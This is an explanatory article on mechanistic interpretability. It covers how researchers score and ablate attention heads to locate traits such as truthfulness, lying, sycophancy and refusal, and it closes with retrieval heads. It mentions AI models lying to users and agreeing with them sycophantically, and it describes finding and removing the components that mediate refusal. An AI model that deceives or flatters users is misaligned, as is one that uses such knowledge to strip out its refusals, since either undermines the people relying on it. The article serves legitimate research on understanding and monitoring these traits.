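# Localizing behavioural dispositions to individual attention heads

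## What would it mean for a disposition to sit in an attention head?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, neural networks that produce text one piece at a time. A large transformer contains thousands of attention heads, small units that work in parallel and carry information from earlier words to later ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's behaviour, have credited small groups of these heads with traits such as truthfulness, lying, refusal of harmful requests and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). They have credited other heads with retrieving information from the prompt. If these attributions hold, developers could monitor or adjust a trait at a few known places in the network. Whether they hold depends partly on what "this head carries truthfulness" means, and it can mean at least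 five different things.

### Heads, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream runs through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds to it twice. The attention heads add first, and they are the only components that bring in information from other positions. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds a vector computed from the stream at that position alone. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

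*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream in a large model can have tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128, so two heads can easily write into separate parts of the stream and never interact.

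The vector that one head adds to the stream is its write vector. For head h at position t it is

w_h(t) = W_O · Σ_s A(t,s) · W_V · x(s)

where x(s) is the residual stream at position s, and the sum runs over all positions up to and including t. It is easiest to take the formula from the right. The matrix W_V extracts a short vector from the stream at each position. The attention weights A(t,s), which add up to one, mix these short vectors into a single one, and the matrix W_O expands the mixture back to the size of the stream. The weights themselves come from two further matrices, W_Q and W_K. One turns the stream at position t into a query, the other turns the stream at every position s into a key, and a closer match between query and key gives a larger weight.

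W_Q and W_K determine where a head attends, while W_V and W_O determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. A head might attend strongly to the user's stated opinion but write only that the sentence is in the past tense. A suggestive attention map is therefore poor evidence that a head contributes to sycophancy.

A layer's whole attention output is the sum of its heads' write vectors:

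attention(t) = w_1(t) + w_2(t) + … + w_H(t)

Textbooks usually concatenate the heads' short vectors instead and multiply the result by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into blocks, one per head, gives the sum above, which is why we can speak of a single head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that if code mistakenly zeroes some channels after this multiplication, it removes a small part of every head's contribution without fully removing any single head.

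Additivity is limited, though. Heads in the same layer do not affect one another, but heads in later layers receive a stream that already contains the earlier write vectors, and their attention weights depend on it nonlinearly. Removing a head therefore subtracts its vector and also changes what later components compute.

### Operations, facts and dispositions

Some of what a model does is easy to trace to specific components. Take the string A B C A B, where the natural continuation is C. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes how two heads in a small model predict that C. The earlier head writes each token's identity into the next position, and the later head uses this information to find what followed B the last time. This operation is a fixed procedure with a definite input and output, and an experimenter can check it on a single token. A stored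 fact is about as compact, since "The Colosseum is in" should raise the score of "Rome", and the experimenter has only that score to measure. The studies reviewed in the survey locate such factual associations mainly in MLPs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains dispositions in terms of stimulus conditions and characteristic manifestations. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. Solubility has one trigger and one result, but a fragile thing may shatter, crack or collapse, and it may do so when twisted or shaken as well as when struck. Sycophancy looks much more like fragility, since a sycophantic model might praise a bad poem, abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or leave out an unwelcome fact.

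This makes a disposition hard to trace. It shows over whole answers, whereas most methods for tracing a computation through a network explain one chosen token, and Barez and colleagues regard behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as an open challenge. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) warns that a model's self-reports may not match its behaviour. Instead of asking models about themselves or using multiple-choice questions, that study put 2,300 situational judgement tests to 25 models, let them answer freely, and had another model match each answer to a reference action.

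A further problem is how wide a range of prompts a disposition must hold across. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that a measured profile describes a model only to the extent that it recurs across items, framings and tasks. *EigenBench* (2025) scored the behaviour of five models under each of five persona instructions (neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate). The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores, and the underlying model the other 21%. Some differences between models therefore persist across prompts, but a head that matters for truthfulness under one persona might matter little under another.

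A disposition could still have a location in a reasonably clean sense. On the philosopher David Lewis's analysis, an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that would, together with the trigger, cause the manifestation. For the glass, that property is presumably something about its molecular structure. Saying that truthfulness sits in certain heads means that those heads make up all or most of the corresponding property of the model. Good behaviour on a test set does not show whether they do because, as *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) puts it, outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them.

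### Five claims about one head

Suppose a model with 24 layers of 16 attention heads each tends to correct false statements. Across many prompts like a request for a postcard from "Sydney, the capital of Australia", it corrects the error 80% of the time. On matched prompts with a true statement ("Canberra, the capital of Australia"), it makes a needless correction 2% of the time.

In this model, an MLP in layer 13 triggers the correction whenever the stream at the prompt's last token contains more than 1 unit of a direction d. Heads A and B, both in layer 12, each write 1.5 units along d if the statement is false and nothing along d if it is true. Head C, in the same layer, writes an equally clear signal along a different direction, which no later component uses. Head D, in layer 9, carries the name of the country to the last token, where A, B and C depend on it.

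| Heads under test | Probe accuracy, true against false statement | Corrections on true statements, after patching from a false-statement run | Corrections on false statements, after ablation | Right answers to ordinary geography questions, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 2% | 80% | 90% |
| A | 97% | 76% | 78% | 90% |
| C | 98% | 2% | 80% | 90% |
| D | 50% | 2% | 5% | 22% |
| A and B together | 98% | 78% | 10% | 88% |
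| Two random heads in layer 12 | 55% | 2% | 79% | 90% |

**The trait is decodable there.** A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. A probe on head C distinguishes true statements from false ones 98% of the time, slightly better than a probe on A, but C has no influence on the answer. Barez and colleagues make the general point that an activation can hold information, perhaps left over from earlier processing, that no later part of the model uses.

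**Steering there changes the trait.** Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Suppose that adding 2 units of d to head A's write vector on true-statement prompts raises the rate of needless corrections from 2% to 77%. Adding the same vector to head C's output must also give 77%, because the layer sums its heads' outputs and the MLP receives only the total. (If the experimenter adds the vector before W_O, d must be a direction that C's own output matrix can produce.) A successful steering experiment therefore shows that later components respond to d, but not which head normally supplies it.

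The model with a vector added at head C mimics the disposition, in the philosophical sense that it shows the behaviour without having the disposition. In an example of Lewis's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a person who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks when struck, although it isn't fragile. *Functional Emotion Without Character* proposes distinguishing a locally steered response from a stable disposition by sustaining the perturbation, releasing it, and measuring recovery in matched contexts that do not supply the original cue again.

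**The head is sufficient.** Two papers could mean quite different things by this, depending on the test they use. The usual test is activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Copying head A's output from the Sydney prompt into the Canberra run makes the needless correction appear, since 1.5 units is over the threshold. A is therefore sufficient to restore the behaviour, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the phrase in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. But the rest of the network is still running and contributes much of the computation. Barez and colleagues define a stricter score, which measures how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the chosen components is held at reference values. A alone would score close to zero, because the frozen MLP could no longer turn A's signal into a correction.

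**The head is necessary.** Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or some other uninformative value. The survey by Barez and colleagues defines the necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. Head A scores 1 − 78/80, or about 0.03, because B compensates for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such a structure to an OR gate, where either input is enough, and point out that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. In real models, a later component may start to compensate only after the ablation, by changing its output to make up part of the lost performance.

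Head D is the reverse case. Its necessity score is 1 − 5/80, or 0.94, but patching it restores nothing. The replacement value matters a great deal here. Zeroing D's output does severe damage, but replacing its output on the Sydney prompt with its output on the Canberra prompt would do none, because both prompts concern Australia. Patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts.

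**The effect is specific.** Without head D the model corrects almost nobody, but it also fails most ordinary geography questions. Barez and colleagues measure specificity by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. For D that is 75/(75 + 68), or 0.52, barely above the 0.5 of a head that damages both equally. For A and B together it is 70/(70 + 2), or 0.97. Removing the two random heads, which serve as a matched control, causes a drop of only one percentage point, so the damage from removing A and B does not come merely from losing two heads in that layer.

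An experiment can also show that attention heads have a causal effect without establishing that the effect is specific. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports five heads whose removal had a larger effect than removing random and layer-matched controls, and the effect replicated on data not used to choose the heads. However, the heads' specificity to the task was not robust.

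Among the invented model's heads, C has the highest probe accuracy, and ablating D alone does the most damage. Ranking the heads by either measure would not reveal the pair that produces the correction.

### A few dedicated heads or many small contributions

These tests draw on two opposing views of how a model might hold a disposition. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the tension as one between specialization and redundancy. If a disposition depends on dedicated heads, a few heads supply the signal and the rest of the network acts on it. Removing those heads should then eliminate the trait and leave most other abilities intact, while removing a few random heads should have very little effect.

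In the opposite picture, nearly every component contributes a little. Suppose that 300 of the invented model's 384 heads each wrote 0.01 units along d, for a total of 3. Removing any ten of them would cut the total to 2.9, and the correction would still happen. Bringing the signal below the threshold would require removing more than 200 heads, which would badly damage the model in other ways. Steering along d and probing the residual stream would both work just as well as in the dedicated case, so these two results, which are among the easiest to obtain, can't be used to distinguish the two pictures.

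Heads A and B illustrate an intermediate case, in which a disposition sits in a small set of heads that partly duplicate one another. This would fit Barez and colleagues' summary that a circuit (a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour) is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. Heads may also be the wrong units to count, if one functional unit spans several of them.

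The intermediate picture is the hardest to confirm by brute force. Testing the 384 heads one at a time takes 384 ablations and would miss A and B. Testing every pair takes 73,536, and every set of three about 9.4 million. Researchers therefore tend to score each head with a method that takes less compute, then intervene on the highest-scoring heads as a group, so their results depend heavily on the score.

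## How are heads scored for a behaviour?

A head score is a number that relates one head to one behaviour, calculated over a set of prompts. The scores that take the least compute come from running the model normally and recording each head's output. Others take more compute and come from changing a head's output and measuring how the model's answer changes. Only these give direct evidence that the head affects the behaviour.

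### Reading what a head writes

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a separate linear probe on each of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and paired each question with true and false answers to get 5,918 examples. The model read each example, and they recorded every head's output at the last token. The probe for head h is

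p_h = sigmoid(θ_h · x_h)

where x_h is the head's short output vector before W_O expands it, θ_h is a vector of learned weights, and the sigmoid function turns their product into a probability that the answer is true. Li and colleagues fitted the weights on four fifths of the examples and scored each head on the rest:

accuracy_h = correctly classified examples / all held-out examples

Many heads scored about 50%, no better than guessing, and the best reached 83.3%. A high score supports only one of the five claims, that the trait is decodable at that head.

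Probe accuracy ignores how much a head writes, so a head with a tiny but consistent signal can score very well. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, measures size instead. To score heads for sycophancy, he compares prompts in which the user states a wrong answer with prompts in which the user states the right one. He averages each head's write vector over the two sets and takes the length of the difference:

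norm_h = ‖w̄_h⁺ − w̄_h⁻‖

Here w̄_h⁺ and w̄_h⁻ are the two averages. This score is also evidence only about decodability, and even a large value doesn't guarantee decodability, because the individual vectors may vary so much that the two sets overlap.

The third score asks how much of the difference lies along a direction that researchers have already linked to the disposition:

projection_h = d · (w̄_h⁺ − w̄_h⁻)

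where d has length one. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) uses this form for refusal, and a negative value there means that a component writes against the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, project a head's output on harmful instructions, without subtracting anything. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a trained refusal probe takes the place of the direction and receives one head's contribution at a time.

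Norm and projection can rank two heads in opposite orders. For example, a residual stream with two dimensions might have a truthfulness direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

| | Head E | Head F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean write vector, truthful prompts | (6, 1) | (4, 5) |
| Mean write vector, untruthful prompts | (−2, 6) | (1, 1) |
| Difference | (8, −5) | (3, 4) |
| Norm of the difference | √(64 + 25) ≈ 9.4 | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
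| Projection onto d | 0.6 × 8 − 0.8 × 5 = 0.8 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 |

Head E's output changes nearly twice as much as F's, but almost all of the change is at right angles to d. This change may reflect some other difference between the prompts, such as their wording. Pandey found a related problem in Gemma-3-27B, a Google model. Heads in its first layer had output norms about 100 times those of heads in other layers, and these first-layer heads dominated the ranking. Among the top 20 heads, however, the vectors for sycophancy and lying pointed in almost unrelated directions (their mean cosine was 0.06, where 1 would mean identical directions). Pandey excluded the model from the head-by-head analysis.

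Projection is a better guide than norm if d is right, but d usually comes from the same kind of data. The common method subtracts the mean residual stream on one set of prompts from the mean on another. Since the stream is a sum of write vectors, any head whose output differs between the sets affects d, whether or not the model uses that output. In the invented 24-layer model from the previous section, heads A and B each write 1.5 units along the direction that triggers a correction. Suppose that head C, which has no influence on the behaviour, writes 1.5 units at right angles to that direction, and that nothing else in the stream differs between the sets. The resulting d is slightly off, and C scores 0.67 along it, half of A's 1.34.

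A projection can support a causal claim only when combined with an intervention. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) scored heads by their alignment with a direction common to two types of refusal, then ablated the top five. In all three models, this reduced the projection onto that direction more than ablating random heads did. This is evidence that the heads supply the direction, but the experiment measured the projection rather than the refusal rate, and the paper says the results do not establish a complete causal circuit.

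### Changing what a head writes

If h(x′) is a head's output on a contrasting prompt x′, the head's activation-patching score on prompt x is

patch_h = F(x, with h set to h(x′)) − F(x)

F is a number that stands for the behaviour, usually a logit difference, which is the model's score (logit) for one next token minus its score for another. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) choose an x on which the behaviour occurs. If patching the head lowers F, the head is necessary relative to that contrast. Patching in the other direction is the sufficiency test from the previous section.

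Every head needs its own run, which is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. A backward pass, the calculation that supplies gradients in training, shows how fast F would change if each head's output moved slightly. Multiplying this gradient by the change that patching would make gives

attribution_h = (h(x′) − h(x)) · ∂F/∂h

with the gradient taken on prompt x. The estimate is accurate if F responds in a straight line. In the invented model it fails completely because of the MLP's threshold. Far below the threshold a small nudge does nothing, the gradient is zero, and so head A scores zero, although actually patching it has a large effect.

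Real networks are smoother, but Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of missed components. Attention weights can be saturated, so they barely respond to small changes, and a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel, so a small error in either is large relative to their sum. Their improved version recomputes the attention weights exactly and repeats the backward pass, removing a different layer's gradient each time. They use even this version only to shortlist components, and patch the highest-ranked ones exactly before trusting the ranking.

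Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the errors, since a component's estimate tends to be wrong in the same way each time. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used exact patching on some prompts to learn each head's typical error in two Qwen models. Subtracting this typical error cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% on a fact-completion task. On a different task, the same correction made one model's estimates 52% worse. Zhang, Zheng and Wang also warn that accurate effects for single components do not imply that a group of components will reproduce the behaviour.

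Path patching tests one connection. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it to trace how the small model GPT-2 picks the right name at the end of a sentence about two people. To test the connection from head h to a later component r, they give h its output from x′, freeze all other heads at their original outputs, and save the value r* that r would take. They then run x once more with only r changed:

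path_h→r = F(x, with r set to r*) − F(x)

As in ordinary patching, the result supports sufficiency or necessity for that route, depending on which prompt has the behaviour. If r is the final residual stream, the score measures the head's direct effect on the output. A direct effect here can pass through MLPs but not through other heads, because Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute. Head A gets a large score, and head D, which works only through other heads, scores zero. Under a stricter definition that also excludes paths through MLPs, A would score zero too. Researchers usually work backwards, first finding the heads that affect the output and then the heads that affect those, as *The Same But Different* (2024) describes.

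An ablation score needs no contrasting prompt. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, introduced one for refusal under the name Ships. In the form that *SafeSeek* (2026) gives, it is

Ships_h = average over harmful prompts of max(0, P(refusal) − P(refusal, with h removed))

where P is a probability. This measures necessity, and repeating the ablation on unrelated tasks would test whether the effect is specific. (The result also depends on what replaces the head's output, a problem that gets its own section below.) The max(0, …) has two side effects. A head that suppresses refusal scores zero, and *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports that such heads exist. And if removing a head raises the probability by 0.1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, the head scores 0.05 although its average effect is nil.

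### Causal Head Gating

All of these scores treat heads one at a time, or one connection at a time. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fit a number for every head simultaneously. They multiply each head's output, just before W_O, by a gate G_h between 0 (the head is off) and 1 (the head is untouched). The model's weights stay fixed. Only the gates change, so as to minimise

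loss = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ_h σ⁻¹(G_h)

over a dataset of prompts x and target texts y. The first term falls as the model gives the target texts more probability, so it opens the gates of helpful heads and closes those of harmful ones. But it leaves an ambiguity. A gate may end up near 1 because the head is essential, or because the head makes no difference and nothing ever pushed its gate down.

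The second term resolves this. The function σ⁻¹ (the inverse of the sigmoid) grows with the gate, and Nam and colleagues clip it so that it pushes on the gates only weakly compared with the first term. They fit the gates once with λ = 0, then twice more from that starting point. A positive λ pushes gates towards 1 and yields G⁺, while a negative λ pushes them towards 0 and yields G⁻. A gate will move towards 1 in one fit and towards 0 in the other only if its head hardly affects the task.

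| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Predicted effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ | performance falls |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | no change |

A head with G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.10, for example, scores 0.10 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and 0.86 for irrelevance. (The running text of *Causal Head Gating* prints the irrelevance score as G⁻ × (1 − G⁺), which would give this head 0.005. The formula in its table of roles, used here, is the one that fits the definition.)

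Nam and colleagues tested the method on four Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using grammar, common-sense and mathematics tasks. Switching heads off in order of their scores had the predicted effects. About 63% of heads were irrelevant to grammar, compared with 39% for mathematics.

The roles were much less stable than these totals suggest. On the grammar task, between 68% and 73% of a model's heads counted as facilitating in at least one of ten fits with different random seeds, but no more than 1.5% did so in all ten. Duplicates such as heads A and B could cause this, since a fit that favours closed gates could keep either one and drop the other. Head A would then count as facilitating in some fits and irrelevant in others.

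A single fit therefore supports the sufficiency of a group of heads, since those with high G⁻ can sustain the task while most other heads are suppressed and the MLPs run normally. A head that remains open across many fits is a reasonable candidate for necessity. A contrastive version tests specificity by fitting one set of gates to preserve performance on one dataset and destroy it on another. On a task of converting singular nouns to plural, gates fitted on five other tasks reduced accuracy from 98% to 92% when the prompt gave examples, and from 98% to 0% when it gave an instruction. Gates fitted for the reverse effect were less selective. They reduced accuracy with examples to 0%, but also reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%.

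These were all tasks with target texts, not dispositions. A set of refusals or honest answers could presumably serve as targets, but the gates would then favour heads that help produce those exact words.

### The cost for a thousand heads

The formulas give the number of runs for 200 pairs of contrasting prompts on a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. The ablation row assumes one run per head on 200 prompts.

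| Score | Runs of the model | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 400, plus 1,024 small classifiers | decodable |
| Difference norm | 400 | at most decodable |
| Projection | 400, plus finding d | decodable; causal only with an intervention |
| Attribution patching | 400 forward, 200 backward | a first estimate of sufficiency or necessity |
| Activation patching | about 205,000 | sufficient or necessary, depending on direction |
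| Path patching, heads to output | about 205,000 | the same, for one route |
| Path patching, every pair of heads | about 100 million | the same, for one route |
| Ablation | about 205,000 | necessary; specific, with control tasks |
| Learned gates | three fits by gradient descent | sufficient as a group; specific, if contrastive |

No score in the table tests the claim that steering at a head changes the trait. That takes a separate experiment.

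Nam and colleagues report that fitting gates takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. Pandey skipped head-by-head patching for models of 32 billion parameters or more. He gives the time for one sweep as over 50 GPU-hours in one appendix and over 100 in another. For those models he ranked heads by norm and patched the top group as a unit.

The norm is only a rough substitute for patching. Pandey reports in the main text that patching reproduces the norm ranking in the smaller models, but the correlations in the appendix are only 0.41 to 0.61, so the norm accounts for 17% to 37% of the variance in patching effects. That is good enough to shortlist heads, but not to put much weight on their exact ranks.

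### Choices that change the ranking

Each write vector belongs to one token position, and that position determines what a head's score measures. Two researchers can therefore apply the same formula to the same model and get different heads. Li and colleagues recorded activations at the end of an answer that the dataset supplied, so their probes detect whether a given answer is true. Pandey recorded them at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered, which is closer to the point where the model chooses whether to agree. Even small errors matter, so Pandey had to correct for chat tokenizers that merge neighbouring spaces and silently shift the position.

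The contrast between prompts matters at least as much. Pandey compared the 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B with the largest norms for sycophancy to the top 15 for other contrasts. Thirteen of them were also in the top 15 for a contrast between right and wrong answers to factual questions. When he removed correctness from this contrast, the overlap fell to 5. Changing the source of the trivia questions left the scores almost the same (a correlation of about 0.99). The type of contrast seems to affect the scores far more than the particular facts do.

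The choice of F also matters. A logit difference on the first token is sensitive and takes little compute, whereas a judged answer of 100 tokens takes 100 successive generation steps and a judge to read it. But *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that no single token reliably identifies a refusal, so a one-token score is only a proxy. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) define the probability of lying in one experiment as one minus the probability of the only correct token. They define the probability of hallucination the same way, so the score can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake unless the prompts do.

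The measures can also disagree about the size of an effect. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B with vectors derived from 5% of the questions, the share of truthful answers, judged from full text, rose from 31.6% to 49.1%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version, which compares the probabilities of fixed answers, rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. Pandey found the opposite pattern in Mistral-7B. Switching off all heads and restoring the top-ranked ones moved the logit difference from −1.43 to −0.87, but the model still never agreed with the user.

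Finally, researchers have to use the scores to choose a group of heads. Li and colleagues took the 48 heads with the highest probe accuracy. Selecting heads individually requires no extra computation, but it tends to pick heads that carry the same information. A probe that received the outputs of all heads together reached 84.4% accuracy, hardly better than the 83.3% of the best single head, so most of what the other heads contain about truth must be redundant for this probe.

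Huan and colleagues select heads greedily because there are about 2.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 12 heads from 1,024. They ablate each head in turn, keep the one with the largest effect, and then look for the best head to add to it. Finding 12 heads takes 12,222 ablations per prompt. Zhou and colleagues' Sahara algorithm also builds its group step by step, choosing heads whose joint removal most changes the model's internal representation of harmful queries.

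Greedy search can find pairs that single-head scores miss, but it must choose its first head by those scores. In the invented model it would start with head D, whose removal breaks nearly everything, unless the experimenter also penalised damage to ordinary geography questions. With D excluded, removing A lowers the correction rate by only one percentage point more than removing two random heads does. If the search picks A on that small difference, it will find B next, because removing both nearly eliminates the correction. If a third head wrote the same signal, removing any one or two of the three would leave enough of it to trigger the correction, and the search would have almost nothing to guide it to the group.

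## What do retrieval heads, the clearest case, show?

A retrieval head is an attention head that finds information earlier in the prompt and copies it into the answer. Researchers usually look for these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They hide one sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask a question that only this sentence answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this test to identify retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. One of their hidden sentences said that the best way to enjoy San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

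### Counting copied tokens

Wu and colleagues credit a head with copying a token if, as the model generates that token, the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token inside the needle. The retrieval score is

retrieval_h = needle tokens that h copied / all tokens in the needle

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. They averaged this over about 600 tests per model (three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten positions in the text), and checked that the model could not answer from memory. The score involves no intervention, and it ignores what the head writes.

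The models came from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5). Between 45% and 73% of their heads scored zero. Only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. That is roughly 30 to 60 heads in a model with 1,024. Fine-tuned versions of a model had nearly the same retrieval heads as the original, with correlations above 0.8.

Masking the heads supplied the causal evidence. When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads had a much smaller effect. (A later section covers what makes a control properly matched.)

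Masking the strongest retrieval heads made the model leave out details, for example mentioning the sandwich but not the park. Masking more heads made it invent an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Unmasked models sometimes hallucinated too, and when they did, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which carries little information. In a third kind of error, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage, which the model then copied.

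Wu and colleagues also tested one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on more realistic tasks. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads reduced the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1%, while masking random heads made no significant difference. On exam questions, school mathematics and questions that combine several paragraphs, masking either kind of head had little effect when the model answered directly. When it wrote out its reasoning first (chain of thought), masking retrieval heads significantly reduced performance, and the model overlooked important details of the question. This makes sense because each step of written reasoning depends on earlier text. But the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because a model of this size probably answers few mathematics questions correctly without working, which leaves little accuracy to lose.

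### Why retrieval suits heads

Only attention heads move information between positions, so some of them must carry a random passphrase from the prompt to the answer, but how many do so is an open question. The experimenter knows the correct answer and exactly where it appears in the text, so they can check each head at each generated token.

Dispositions such as sycophancy are only partly like retrieval. A user's opinion must also pass through some attention head to influence the answer, but what the model then does with that opinion could depend on any component.

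### Different scores find different heads

The retrieval score detects only literal copying. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead measured how strongly each head attends from the question to the relevant passage, using 70 realistic questions about long chat histories. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' score. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, whereas masking Wu and colleagues' heads did much less damage. Changing the sample of questions altered the list far less than changing the score did, since lists from three separate samples shared 50 to 57 of their top 64 heads.

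Both scores measure only where a head attends. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) scores what heads write. Its score takes the part of a head's write vector that comes from the needle, projects it onto the direction that raises the correct answer's logit, and subtracts the same quantity for an equal length of other text. This can find a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" but writes "Yuki", the name of the person the question is about. The paper's test questions share no wording with the needle, so the model has to understand the needle to find it.

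Ablating the top 50 heads by this score reduced Qwen3-8B's performance on these questions from 0.401 to zero, while ablating the top 50 by Wu and colleagues' score reduced it only to 0.292. Performance stayed close to normal when Gema and colleagues ablated heads that contribute just as strongly to the answer, but mostly from text outside the needle. This suggests that the drop isn't simply the result of removing heads that write the answer. Gema and colleagues' score isn't always the better one, however. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 heads chosen by attention alone reduced performance to 0.118, compared with 0.369 using their score.

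In the preprint *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026), an independent researcher, repeated the basic masking experiment on two newer models using a simplified version of the original score. The table gives his results and those of Gema and colleagues for Qwen3-8B.

| Study | Model | Heads disabled | Test | Before | After | After disabling random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
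| Bayram | OLMo-2-7B | 87 | needle, exact match | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Bayram | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | needle, exact match | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Gema and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 50 | needle without shared wording | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.36–0.40 |
| Gema and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 50 | questions across several paragraphs | 0.55 | 0.08 | within 0.05 of before |
| Gema and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 50 | tracking an object through a story | 0.62 | 0.20 | within 0.05 of before |

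The effects are large and they replicate, so there is good evidence that a small group of heads is necessary for retrieval, but not that any particular head is. Gema and colleagues compared their ten highest-scoring heads with the top ten by activation patching, and found only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They recommend treating the heads on their list as collectively causal. Bayram found a similar problem with detection. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 22% of the heads identified by either the original copying score or a stricter one were identified by both.

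Disabling too few heads can also hide an effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, Bayram zeroed the dimensions that help a head distinguish distant positions. Zeroing them in 30% of the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points relative to a control. The drop was 58.5 points with half of the heads and 97.5 with all of them. An experimenter who stopped at 30% might have concluded that these dimensions don't matter.

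Disabling too many heads causes a different problem. The model may start repeating itself, and its failure to retrieve is then weak evidence about retrieval. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), which studied models that process both text and images, masked the top 5% of heads because masking 10% made the models repeat the same phrase or characters much more often.

### Heads that change with every token

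Even a good list of retrieval heads describes an average over many tokens. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying criterion to each generated token separately, classing each head as active or inactive at that step. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active per step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at least once. The active set also changed quickly. Two neighbouring steps had a Jaccard similarity of 0.28 (the number of heads active in both steps divided by the number active in at least one), so two sets of 13 would share only five or six heads.

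Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of heads misses much of the retrieval activity. The similarity between the active heads and a fixed top 20 was 0.35, and it fell to 0.12 when they extended the list to 100 heads. They take this drop as evidence that the active heads are not drawn from a somewhat larger fixed pool.

Their numbers support the opposite conclusion. Jaccard similarity divides by the size of the combined set, so 13 active heads can't score above 0.13 against a list of 100, even if all 13 are on it. The exact value was 0.1236, which means about 12.4 of the 13 were on the list. By the same calculation, the list included at least 89% of the active heads in Qwen3-8B and about 99% in each of the other three models. A list of 20 heads is therefore too short, but 100 heads (6% to 15% of the total, depending on the model) cover nearly all the copying at a typical step, with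 a different few active for each token.

Lin and colleagues also masked the active heads at every step. They ran the model once to find these heads, discarded the token it produced, then masked the heads and generated the token again. This damaged retrieval much more than masking a similar number of random heads or heads from the fixed list. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because this procedure picks exactly the heads that are about to copy the next token, while some heads on the fixed list would have been idle at that step.

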